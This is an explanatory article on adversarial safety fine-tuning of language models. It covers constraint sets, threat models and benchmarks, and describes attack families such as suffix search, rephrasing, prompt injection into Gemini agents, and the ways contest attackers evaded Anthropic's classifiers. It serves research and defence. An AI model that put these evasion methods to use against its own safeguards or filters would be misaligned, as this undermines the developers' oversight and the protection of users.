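# Choosing which attacks to train against in worst-case safety fine-tuning of language models

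## What worst-case safety fine-tuning is, and what the constraint set decides

Worst-case safety fine-tuning, which research papers usually call adversarial training, further trains a language model to behave safely on the most damaging prompts that a search can find. A developer starts with a model that already answers some questions and declines others, runs an attack against it, trains it to refuse the prompts the attack found, and then attacks the updated model again. The developer must first choose the constraint set, which is the set of prompts the attack may use. It could include every string the model can read, only fluent sentences, or only prompts a real user might plausibly type.

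Ordinary safety fine-tuning has no constraint set. Developers collect typical harmful requests and train the model to prefer refusing them, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's rankings of answers to guide training. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. This works fairly well for requests that resemble the training examples. But the training lowers the average loss over those examples, and an attacker does not draw prompts from them at random. An attacker may send only a prompt that would appear once in a million requests, which has almost no effect on the average.

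*MIXAT* (2025), a paper on mixing several kinds of attack in training, includes results for models that had only their makers' safety training. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave harmful answers to 10% of 40 harmful requests when the testers asked directly. When they also tried six kinds of attack on each request, at least one attempt worked for all 40. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figures were 25% and 90%. These are older models, and each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, but sampling error can't explain differences this large. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that safety training of this kind reduces harmful output in normal use but leaves models highly vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

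### The objective

Worst-case training replaces the typical prompt with the worst permitted one. In symbols, it looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_h}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, x')\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\in D_u}\big[-\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $D_h$ is a collection of harmful requests, $x$ is one of them, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. $N(x)$ is the constraint set for that request, and $x'$ is the prompt the attacker actually sends. The loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is high when the model behaves badly on $x'$. In the second part, the utility term, $D_u$ holds ordinary instructions $u$ with good answers $v$, and $p_\theta(v\mid u)$ is the probability the model gives to the good answer. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary usefulness counts relative to safety.

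The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this reading standard for image classifiers. They valued it for its guarantee. If the maximum loss over the set is small, the loss is small everywhere in the set, so no permitted attack works. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside the set.

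Worst-case fine-tuning also assumes that the search finds the maximum, which is optimistic for text. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on one A100 processor to produce a single attack prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters. Their training method, R2D2, therefore keeps a pool of attack prompts and improves a few of them by a few steps at a time. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes the search space as determined by the chosen attacks, which is a fair description of practice. A developer may define a huge constraint set but train only on the small part that one algorithm reaches in the time available.

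Averaging over requests is also a choice, and it lets a model do very badly on a few requests if it does well on the rest. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes WARDEN, which gives more weight to hard adversarial examples without changing the attack.

For language models the loss has three parts, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced. Leaving out the averages and the weight $\lambda$, *MIXAT* writes it as

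$$\underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')}_{\text{away}}\;\;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x')}_{\text{toward}}\;\;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(v\mid u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

where $\hat y$ is a harmful answer the attacker wants and $y_s$ a safe one, typically a short refusal. The away part falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Since a model can phrase harm in endless ways, pushing down one harmful answer is not enough, and the toward part gives the model something definite to say instead. Neither part would object to a model that refuses everything. The utility part is there to prevent that, and Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, report that the R2D2 team found it necessary for exactly this reason. There are other ways to hold the model in place. Hu and colleagues penalise departures from the original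 model's answers on ordinary prompts, and one of the two methods of Xhonneux and colleagues builds the comparison with the original model into the safety loss and needs no ordinary data at all.

Suppose that training lowers the probability of the harmful answer under an attack prompt from 50% to 1%. With natural logarithms, the away part drops by 3.9. Lowering the probability from 1% to 0.01% would reduce it by a further 4.6, though by then the model hardly ever produces that answer. Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-off values because training would otherwise keep lowering the probability for ever smaller practical gains. R2D2 instead uses $-\log(1-p_\theta(\hat y\mid x'))$, which flattens out as the probability nears zero, but when Xhonneux and colleagues tried it in their own setting, they got a considerably worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

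Strictly speaking, this is no longer a min-max problem over one loss, because the attacker in these methods looks for the prompt that makes $\hat y$ most likely, not the one that makes the refusal least likely or maximises the sum. Xhonneux and colleagues point this out and leave a separate attack on the safe answer to future work. The min-max formula is best treated as an ideal that these procedures approximate.

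### Why text has no ready-made set

Mądry and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10) while an attacker altered the pictures. An image is a list of pixel values, so a natural limit on the attacker is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. In mathematical terms, the images within this distance of the original form a ball around it. The ball stands for perceptual similarity, because a picture that has changed so little still looks like the same digit and should get the same label.

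They set $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 for the digits, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at 8 for the photographs, on a scale from 0 to 255. The digit network then classified 98.8% of untouched images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the test. For the photograph network, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. When they varied $\varepsilon$ at test time, both networks did as well or better below the trained value. The digit network also had some resistance to a kind of change it wasn't trained on, limited by total length instead of pixel by pixel, but its accuracy fell sharply when $\varepsilon$ rose just above the trained value. Increasing $\varepsilon$ in training is not always workable, because an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, leaving no digit to classify.

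Researchers have not agreed on a counterpart for text. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and nobody can move a token by 0.3. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives this discreteness as one reason why the image framework transfers poorly. Counting changed words is a poor substitute because the count doesn't track meaning well. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) turns safe questions into unsafe ones by minimal edits, and one of its pairs differs only in whether the user wants to kill a Python process or a person. A translation, on the other hand, changes every word but keeps the request the same. Hu and colleagues point to models that refuse an elaborate machine-made attack and then comply when someone translates the request into a less common language or puts it in the past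 tense.

It isn't clear whether a past-tense version of a request belongs in $N(x)$. Hu and colleagues treat such failures as a gap in the data. In their view, training handles the neighbourhood of each listed request well enough, but the list covers too little of natural language. A developer could widen $N(x)$ or add requests to $D_h$. These changes have different effects because the objective takes the worst case over $N(x)$ but only an average over $D_h$.

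The requirements for image classifiers and language models also differ. An image classifier should keep its label when the picture changes slightly, which Hu and colleagues call label invariance. For a language model the requirement is output safety, meaning that the model should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt. The prompt that triggers harmful content need not resemble any original request. Mazeika and colleagues make a similar contrast. Classical robustness work deals with bounded changes that preserve meaning, and it makes a network's response smoother. Automated attacks on language models may use any input, and training against them restricts what the model can output.

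With images, the goal itself limits the constraint set, since a change that turned a 3 into an 8 would make the old label wrong. The goal of safe output sets no such limit, and on its own it would justify allowing every possible string. But the "toward" part of the loss trains the model to refuse whatever prompt the search returns, even if the attack failed on that prompt. If $N(x)$ includes prompts that the search has made harmless, the model learns to refuse harmless questions. Designers therefore need some notion of "the same request", mainly so that the model still answers ordinary users' harmless questions.

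### Attack families and the scores that compare them

Most of the literature works with a few attack families, groups of attacks that change a prompt in the same way. *MIXAT* writes the constraint set of each in a common notation:

- Rephrasing attacks rewrite the request in other natural words and keep its intent, and their set is $R(x)$, the rephrasings of $x$.
- Suffix attacks append a searched string of $k$ tokens to the request, and their set is $x \oplus V^k$, where $V$ is the vocabulary and $\oplus$ means joining end to end.
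- Embedding perturbations shift the number vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, and their set is the ball $B(x,\varepsilon)$ of all vectors within distance $\varepsilon$ of the originals.

The suffix set and the embedding ball are defined exactly, but $R(x)$, whose prompts look most like what people write, is not. Nobody can list its members, so in practice it contains whatever the rewriting tool produces. For instance, the attacks PAIR and TAP refine a prompt over many rounds, while PAP draws on 40 fixed persuasion strategies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20 tokens, the suffix set holds about $10^{90}$ strings, which GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the best-known suffix attack, searches by combining gradients with trial and error. The same gradient methods that work for images can search the embedding ball quickly, but most points in it correspond to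 no text that anyone could type.

To compare models, researchers use the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, either a person or another model, decides what counts as harmful. Each ASR covers only one attack, and a model that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another. *MIXAT* therefore also reports an at-least-one ASR, the share of requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds. For the Llama 3 8B model with no added defence, jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded on 82.5% of requests, and at least one of the attacks succeeded on 90%. Adding an attack can raise the at-least-one ASR but not lower it, so scores from different sets of attacks are not comparable.

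The harmful requests usually come from HarmBench, a test suite of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, in categories including cybercrime, chemical weapons, harassment and copyright. Mazeika and colleagues wrote them using the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide, and removed or altered behaviours that many people would want for innocent reasons. They reserved 410 for testing and ask developers not to tune on them. For everything except copyright, the judge is a language model they trained for the task. Its labels matched human labels about 93% of the time, and it counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even when the resulting code would not run.

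A low score on HarmBench alone proves little, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect one. XSTest measures over-refusal, which is the refusal of safe questions. It has 250 safe questions of ten types that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Röttger and colleagues sort the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the model declines but then helps anyway.

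### Two models and three sets

The constraint set can change which model a developer chooses, as an example with invented figures shows. A developer must release one of two trained models. Model A gives a harmful answer to 2% of harmful requests under the worst rephrasing and to 60% under the worst suffix. Model B does so for 40% under the worst rephrasing and 5% under the worst suffix. They do equally well on harmless requests. The minimax choice is the model with the lower worst-case failure rate, which is A if the constraint set contains only rephrasings and B if it contains only suffixes.

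| Permitted attacks | Model A fails on | Model B fails on | Minimax choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasings, $R(x)$ | 2% | 40% | A |
| Suffixes, $x \oplus V^k$ | 60% | 5% | B |
| Either one | 60–62% | 40–45% | B |

The last row gives ranges because the attacker can use whichever family works on a given request. Model A fails on 60% of requests if all those that break it under rephrasing also break it under suffixes, and on 62% if none do. Model B fails less often in either case. The models are the same in every row, but if a developer reports that A is "robust to worst-case attack" without saying which attacks were allowed, the claim is true only for the first row.

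The same arithmetic applies to training, where the developer compares many possible settings of the weights instead of two finished models. Lopsided profiles like these occur in practice. Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2, which trains on suffixes, improved robustness less against attacks unlike the ones in its training.

The third row shouldn't be taken as the safe default, because a maximum doesn't depend on how often attackers use each attack. Suppose each attacker uses a single family, and a share $s$ of them use suffixes. Model A then fails on $2+58s$ per cent of attempts and model B on $40-35s$ per cent, so B does better only when $s$ is above roughly 41%. If one attacker in a hundred uses suffixes, A fails on about 2.6% of attempts and B on nearly 40%, but the minimax rule over both families still selects B. That choice is right if the attacker using suffixes is the one who could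 do serious damage, and poor if all the attackers are after the same minor mischief.

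## Stating who the attacker is and what they control

In the two-model example, the better choice depended on which attacks people use and how much damage each attacker can do. A developer settles such questions in a threat model, a written statement of the attacker's goal, access, means and budget. The developer has to write it before searching for attacks, because afterwards they will be tempted to rule out the ones that the model failed on.

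Security researchers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that each of these should cover the whole product, because the model is only one of the components an attacker has to get past. For a language model, it helps to split capabilities further into which parts of the input the attacker can write, how many turns they get, how long the text can be and what their budget is.

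### The entries

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware wants the answer itself. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read for someone else, such as an email, and wants the model to act against its user. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind tests and trains its Gemini models against such injections. They point out that a model with perfect content safety could still obey an injected instruction, because a request to forward emails breaks no content rule.

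An attacker's access can range from sending queries and reading the answers to holding the model's weights. In between, some attackers can see or estimate the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, which they can use to check whether their search for an attack is making progress. The usual labels, "white-box" for full knowledge and "black-box" for none, are unreliable. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper whose "gray-box" attacker knows nearly everything except the training data, and another that calls much the same attacker "white-box". They recommend stating what the attacker knows about each component of the system.

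The input includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message, and often documents and tool results. Some interfaces also let the caller write the start of the model's answer. A fixed format called a chat template marks where each part begins. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, for example, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who sends one message, gets one reply, and cannot start the answer, remove the system prompt or change the template. They do allow access to the weights, although only one of their five attacks needs it. In practice, anyone who holds the weights can also change the template, but this combination is a reasonable way to test a hosted model cautiously.

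Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SELFDEFEND*, assume an attacker who can only query the model but may send it any prompt.

Most chat services allow many turns, so an attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look innocent. The amount of text the attacker can add also matters, partly because added text can change what the prompt asks for. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that a 20-token suffix is long enough to tell the model to refuse and explain the danger, which makes a harmful request harmless.

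An attacker's budget is hard to state well. Boreiko and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack needs, and Shi and colleagues count queries to the model, but neither measure includes human work. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners were two experts who finished on day 42, while the person who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The team that used 9,982 queries had probably automated the job and spent little effort on it. A cap of 500 queries would have stopped these last two attacks, which took less human effort, but not the experts' attack.

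### How much freedom the attacker has

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most papers on defending classifiers assumed attackers could make only tiny changes to a given input, though few real attackers are limited in this way. They proposed five classes of attacker freedom, which the last column of the table extends to language models.

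| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Language-model case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes no human can detect | They found no convincing one | Invisible changes to a contract that colleagues will also read |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed | One particular harmful request, in new words or with a suffix |
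| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a human | Innocent-sounding audio that controls a voice assistant | Instructions in an email that the victim may read too |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam, or malware that still works | Any request for working malware, whichever program results |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | Any string typed into a private chat |

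Suffix attacks and rephrasings belong to the same class here because both keep the original request. They differ in whether a human reader would find the text odd, but a private chat may have no human reader. Embedding perturbations don't belong to any class because nobody can type them.

A spammer's message must contain the advertisement because the recipient sees what the spammer sent, but someone attacking a chatbot wants the output and can send any nonsense that produces it. So the accurate attack class for a hosted chatbot is usually unconstrained. Requiring training prompts to keep the original request protects users with harmless questions, but it doesn't describe a limit on the attacker.

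Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers use a fixed method that ignores the defender's model, the defender can collect examples of their attacks and train on them. If the defender has to commit to a model first, attackers can tune their prompts to it.

The best-known example in "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" is the stop sign. Many papers imagined an attacker who fools self-driving cars by subtly changing one. This takes skill and may fail, but anyone can knock the sign over, and a safe car must cope with missing signs anyway. Training against a difficult attack achieves little if the attacker has a much easier route to the same goal.

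### Whether real attackers compute their attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues extend this economic view. Any attacker with enough resources succeeds eventually, so a defence can only make attacks more expensive, and attackers will pick the cheapest method that works. They ask developers to estimate how likely an attack is from its cost and benefit to the attacker, then how much damage it would do, and only then whether a countermeasure is worth its cost. Much research instead studies attackers who compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the model's loss. The paper's title states that "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients".

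"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports a search of a database of more than 1,600 AI failures, which returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". It also examines a commercial phishing detector that had marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had 100 that looked like possible adversarial examples. Among those 100, the phishers had changed the style of the company name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. These tricks are decades old and don't require gradients.

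This is decent but incomplete evidence about phishing. The paper concedes that nobody can be certain from a finished page how it was made. The sample also omits any phishing page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate, because such a page would not have been sent to an analyst. And phishing pages from 2022 are a weak guide to how people attack language models now. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the argument to support the view that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit in network intrusion detection.

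Attackers can also run an automated search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives an example from malware, where an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. Against language models, such a search can work better than one that uses gradients. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B behind a filter that rejects improbable text, using 50 harmful requests and three runs. Their search succeeded on 88.0% of attempts without gradients and 42.7% with them. Boreiko and colleagues compared attacks on ten models without a filter and found that a random search called PRS averaged 89% success, against 28% for the gradient-based GCG. PRS also wraps the request in a prewritten template, so the gap isn't due to gradients alone.

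Another reply is that few attackers need to compute anything. Once someone has found a working string, anyone can paste it, and a published tool lets people with no training in machine learning produce more. Results from Chen and colleagues give this some technical support. They reached the 88.0% above by starting each search from the suffix that had worked on the previous request, compared with 36.0% when they started afresh each time. But the same skilled attacker was reusing the suffixes, so the result doesn't measure how often unskilled people reuse attacks. Shi and colleagues focus on attacks that work in many contexts, because someone can build one with few resources and use it against many users at once.

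An attack string is easy to recognise once thousands of people paste it. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who bet that his company would block most published attacks within hours if somebody deployed them at scale. This helps a provider who watches the traffic and can respond quickly, but not anyone who has published a model's weights. In either case, it is more useful for the developer to ask whether a computed string can reach the model than whether the sender computed it.

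### Reasons for leaving a prompt out

Developers can justify leaving a prompt out of the constraint set if another layer reliably blocks it, nobody in the deployment can send it, or its success would do no significant harm.

Before relying on another layer, a developer needs to test the whole product against attackers who know the layer is there. In the test by Chen and colleagues, an attack aimed only at the model succeeded 8.0% of the time once the filter was in place. Searching for attacks against the model and filter together raised the success rate to 88.0%, and a longer search raised it to 99.3%. The judge checked only for refusal phrases, so these figures may overstate how much harmful output the attacks produced, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

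Averages can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues propose having a second model check each prompt while the first answers it. With GPT-4 in both roles, the average success rate of the attacks fell to 5%. The reduction ranged from about 70% to 100%, depending on the attack, and a 70% reduction isn't enough to justify dropping an attack from training.

Layers of defence are more dependable when the attacker can't see or copy them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence, which checks in turn for automation, fake or stolen accounts, abnormal activity and forbidden content. Spammers usually can't tell which check they failed, so they have little to optimise against. A company offering a language model loses this kind of protection if it switches off a layer to save money or sells access to the model without it. Shi and colleagues leave rate limits and monitoring out of their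 threat model so that their attacks don't depend on how a particular product uses Gemini.

It is easier to establish that nobody can send a prompt, because that depends on the interface. If the service accepts only text, no user can submit an embedding perturbation. The developer has to check every route into the model, including the API and products that other companies build on it. Evidence that users rarely send such prompts, such as the phishing study, can justify spending less effort on an attack but not treating it as impossible. The exclusion no longer holds if a new feature lets callers write the start of an answer, or if the weights leak. It also applies only to the threat model. A developer may still train on embedding perturbations, which take less compute to generate, as a substitute for attacks that people can send.

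Judging an answer harmless requires someone who understands the harm in question to compare what the attacker could do with the answer and without it. In the Gemini tests, an injection succeeds only if the model calls a function with the private data in it. If the model just prints the call as text, nothing leaves the system, unless someone has connected the model to software that runs any commands it finds in the output. Similarly, an injection that spoils a summary when the model has no tools may leak a password once the model can send email.

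### Three deployments

The record below applies these entries to three common cases. A real product may differ in details, especially the limits on length and use.

| Entry | Hosted chatbot | Downloadable weights | Agent reading untrusted web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A harmful answer for the attacker's own use | The same | An action the user didn't ask for, such as sending out private data |
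| Access | Queries, perhaps output probabilities | Weights and gradients | Queries from the attacker's own account, perhaps output probabilities |
| Can write | User messages | Every part of the input | Only the retrieved text |
| Turns | Many | Unlimited | One planted text, which may stay in view for later turns |
| Length | The service's limit | The model's limit | As much of the page as the tool passes on |
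| Budget | Rate limits on each account, but free search on public models | The attacker's own hardware, with no monitoring | Long preparation, then few tries on each victim |
| Leave out | Embedding perturbations and prewritten answers, which nobody can send | Only successes that do no harm | Changes to the user's message, which the attacker can't write |
| Reconsider when | The interface changes or a filter goes | A new version is due; old copies stay as they are | The agent gains a tool or a source of text |

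The provider of a hosted chatbot can retrain the model after an attack, and attackers can then look for new attacks on the retrained model. Someone who publishes a model's weights can't change the copies that attackers have downloaded, so attackers can work on them for as long as they like.

None of the limits set by Boreiko and colleagues holds for a downloadable model. Its owner can delete the system prompt, write the start of the model's answer so that it agrees to the request, or retrain the model to stop refusing. The constraint set $N(x)$ contains prompts, so no choice of it covers a change to the weights. Worst-case fine-tuning still has some value, mostly for people who run the published model unchanged and for products that let strangers use it.

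The agent needs a different kind of constraint set. Let $u$ be the user's request, $d$ the private data in the conversation and $a$ the text the attacker plants. Only $a$ can vary. The attacker knows neither $d$ nor, for certain, $u$, and so Shi and colleagues have the attacker look for one text that works as often as possible across conversations. If $S(u,d,a)$ is 1 when the model sends out the data and 0 otherwise, then

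$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[S(u,d,a)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[\max_a S(u,d,a)\big]$$

The left side is the success rate of the best single text. The right side is the success rate when the attacker tailors a text to each conversation, as the training objective for worst-case fine-tuning assumes. These rates can differ greatly. If one text works on half of all conversations and another works on the other half, a single text succeeds 50% of the time and tailored texts succeed 100% of the time. The success rate of an attacker who knows the victim well is somewhere in between.

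The safe answer also changes. The user only wanted a summary and did nothing wrong, so a refusal would be a failure here. The model should carry on with the task or warn the user, as Gemini 2.5 does in an example from Shi and colleagues.

In tests on Gemini 2.0, researchers searched for attack texts using invented conversations that contained a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. They then tried the best texts on 500 conversations that the search had not used. In every setting, at least one of three attacks found a text that worked on more than 70% of these conversations when the model was undefended. The tests left out the public product's extra safeguards and assumed that the agent had already retrieved the planted text.

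Most of the attack data for training Gemini 2.5 came from another method, in which a language model adapts injections that had already worked to new situations. This produces thousands of varied texts, but all of them derive from those earlier attacks. Shi and colleagues report that this kind of training makes the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They don't claim that it makes the model truly robust, because nobody can list every possible attack.

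They also published only part of the threat model they use. They mention other goals, such as making payments on the user's behalf, and many other functions, but report results only for email and calendar functions. They say the rest show the same trends, but outsiders can't check this. A developer whose agent reads web pages can borrow the structure of this threat model but still has to decide which unwanted actions to count and how much each would matter.

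## Choosing which harms count as a successful attack

The constraint set $N(x)$ determines how an attacker may word a harmful request $x$, but a developer defending a chatbot must also decide which requests belong in the training list $D_h$ and which answers count as failures. These two decisions are separate because a model can give a safe answer to a malicious request and a dangerous answer to one that looks innocent.

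### One request under several sets of rules

HarmBench's list of harms ranges from chemical weapons to copyright. MLCommons, an independent organisation, wants the set of hazards in its benchmark *AILuminate* (2025) to become an international standard, so it aims for a list simple enough for industry, academia and civil society to adopt. AI companies also write their own rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI writes a specification for each category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy, to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The rules Anthropic published in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cover only chemical weapons.

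Two organisations can list the same harm and still judge the same answer differently. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about car thieves' most effective strategies. A model could reply with an overview of well-known methods or with step-by-step instructions. The table shows how four sets of written rules apply to each answer, though a person or model using the rules might decide differently.

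| Rules | Overview of known methods | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's earlier policy | Probably a failure, because the request resembles one for advice on wrongdoing | A failure |
| OpenAI's later policy | Acceptable | A failure |
| HarmBench's judge, if the test includes car theft | Probably acceptable, because vague answers and mere discussion don't count | A failure |
| Anthropic's chemical-weapons rules | Acceptable | Acceptable to the classifier, though the model may still refuse |

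Under OpenAI's later policy, the model should refuse to give even the overview if the user adds that they intend to steal a car tonight. The same text can therefore be acceptable or a failure depending on the request, so nobody can label it without seeing the request.

Organisations also disagree about how good a harmful answer has to be to count as a success. HarmBench's judge counts even malware that doesn't run. Sharma and colleagues instead compare each answer with what a model without safety training would say. In their contest for human attackers, an answer had to reach at least half of that model's score on a checklist of technical points, so a vague or incomplete recipe failed.

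### A few severe harms or many lesser ones

The case for counting only a narrow set of harms starts from what a dangerous attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert trying to build a weapon needs reliable, specific and detailed answers to nearly all of their questions. They therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a domain.

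They illustrate the benefit with a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. With an unguarded model, they assume that the attacker completes each step with a probability of 95%. With safeguards, they assume a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting half the detail, which lowers the chance of completing the step to 50%. The attacker's overall chance of success falls from $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, to

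$$(0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.5)^{50}=0.77^{50}\approx 2\times 10^{-6}.$$

The figures are assumptions, and a real attacker could fix a failed step by asking more questions. But the calculation shows why an imperfect defence may help a lot against a long, difficult project. It would help much less against harassment, where one abusive message is enough to cause harm.

A narrow set also makes labelling easier, since rules about weapons can name regulated chemicals, while whether something is harassment depends heavily on context. And it keeps milder harms from outweighing severe ones in the average loss. If 10 of the 500 requests in $D_h$ concern weapons and every request counts equally, they get only 2% of the weight in the safety loss. A developer with a broad list can correct this by giving them more weight.

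Most misuse is less dramatic than weapons development. Yuan and colleagues tested models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. More than half involved illicit wrongdoing, and others involved erotic content, hate speech and private data. The illicit category also includes biological and cyber risks, so the sample doesn't show how rare the most severe requests are. Still, a set of harms that covered only weapons would miss whole categories of misuse.

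A developer can't assume that refusal learned in one category will carry over to another. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned models on successful attacks and found that the improvement did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. This evidence is indirect because it concerns a change of format rather than of harm, but it is a reason to test every category the developer claims to cover.

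A narrow definition of harm that works for a classifier can be unsafe in fine-tuning. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifier is trained to let ransomware and phishing requests through because they are outside its scope, and the model behind it can still refuse them. A developer who fine-tuned the model itself on the same labels would teach it to help with ransomware. A developer who wants a narrow set of harms can more safely search for worst-case prompts only for the severe ones and keep ordinary safety training for the rest.

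### The chemical-weapons classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are the best-measured example of a narrow harm set, but they filter the language model's inputs and outputs instead of fine-tuning it against worst-case attacks. One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score gets too high. The results therefore show how well a narrow definition of harm can work in a filter. Fine-tuning a model on the same definition might do better or worse.

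The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules. Its harmful part covers acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading controls on chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2. Its harmless part includes medicines, household products, the chemistry of fireworks and very basic information about chemical weapons. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each rule, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks to these examples.

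Adding examples generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included a general pool of harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues think the examples help the classifier tell dangerous requests from similar harmless ones. The developer can then set a stricter threshold without blocking more ordinary users.

"Constitutional Classifiers" tested two main versions of its jailbreak defense. An estimated 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of the first version, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, but this version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The second version, which did not go through that human test, reduced the success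 rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and used 23.7% more compute.

The average refusal rate also doesn't measure how refusals are distributed among users. The second version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. A narrow set of harms resembles fewer harmless requests overall, but a chemist may make those requests all day.

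*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of Anthropic's classifiers. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or to have the model answer in code words that the output classifier couldn't interpret without the prompt. The new system judges the answer together with the prompt. A check on the model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

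| | Older design, as rebuilt for comparison | 2026 production system |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier computing cost | 100% | 3.5% |
| Real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Attack attempts | 695,000 | about 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 1 |

A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The new system certainly costs less than the old one, but it is less certain that it is more robust. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the new system could be no more robust than the old one. The refusal rate fell, but by much less than a comparison with the 2025 paper's 0.38% would suggest.

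### Rewrites that lose their intent

Worst-case training assumes that the rewritten prompt $x'$ still asks for the harm in $x$. Human attackers broke this assumption in the contest that Sharma and colleagues ran. Some replaced the name of a toxin with a general word such as "protein" and asked for a long technical answer. Such an answer could score points on the checklist but be of little use to anyone building a weapon.

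In a random sample of the contest prompts, the model with ordinary safety training gave answers that counted as harmful to about 14% of them. The model without any safety training did so for only about 16%, so safety training explains little of the low rate. Sharma and colleagues suspect that many rewritten questions had stopped asking for anything dangerous. Any test of a defence therefore needs a comparison with an undefended model on the same prompts.

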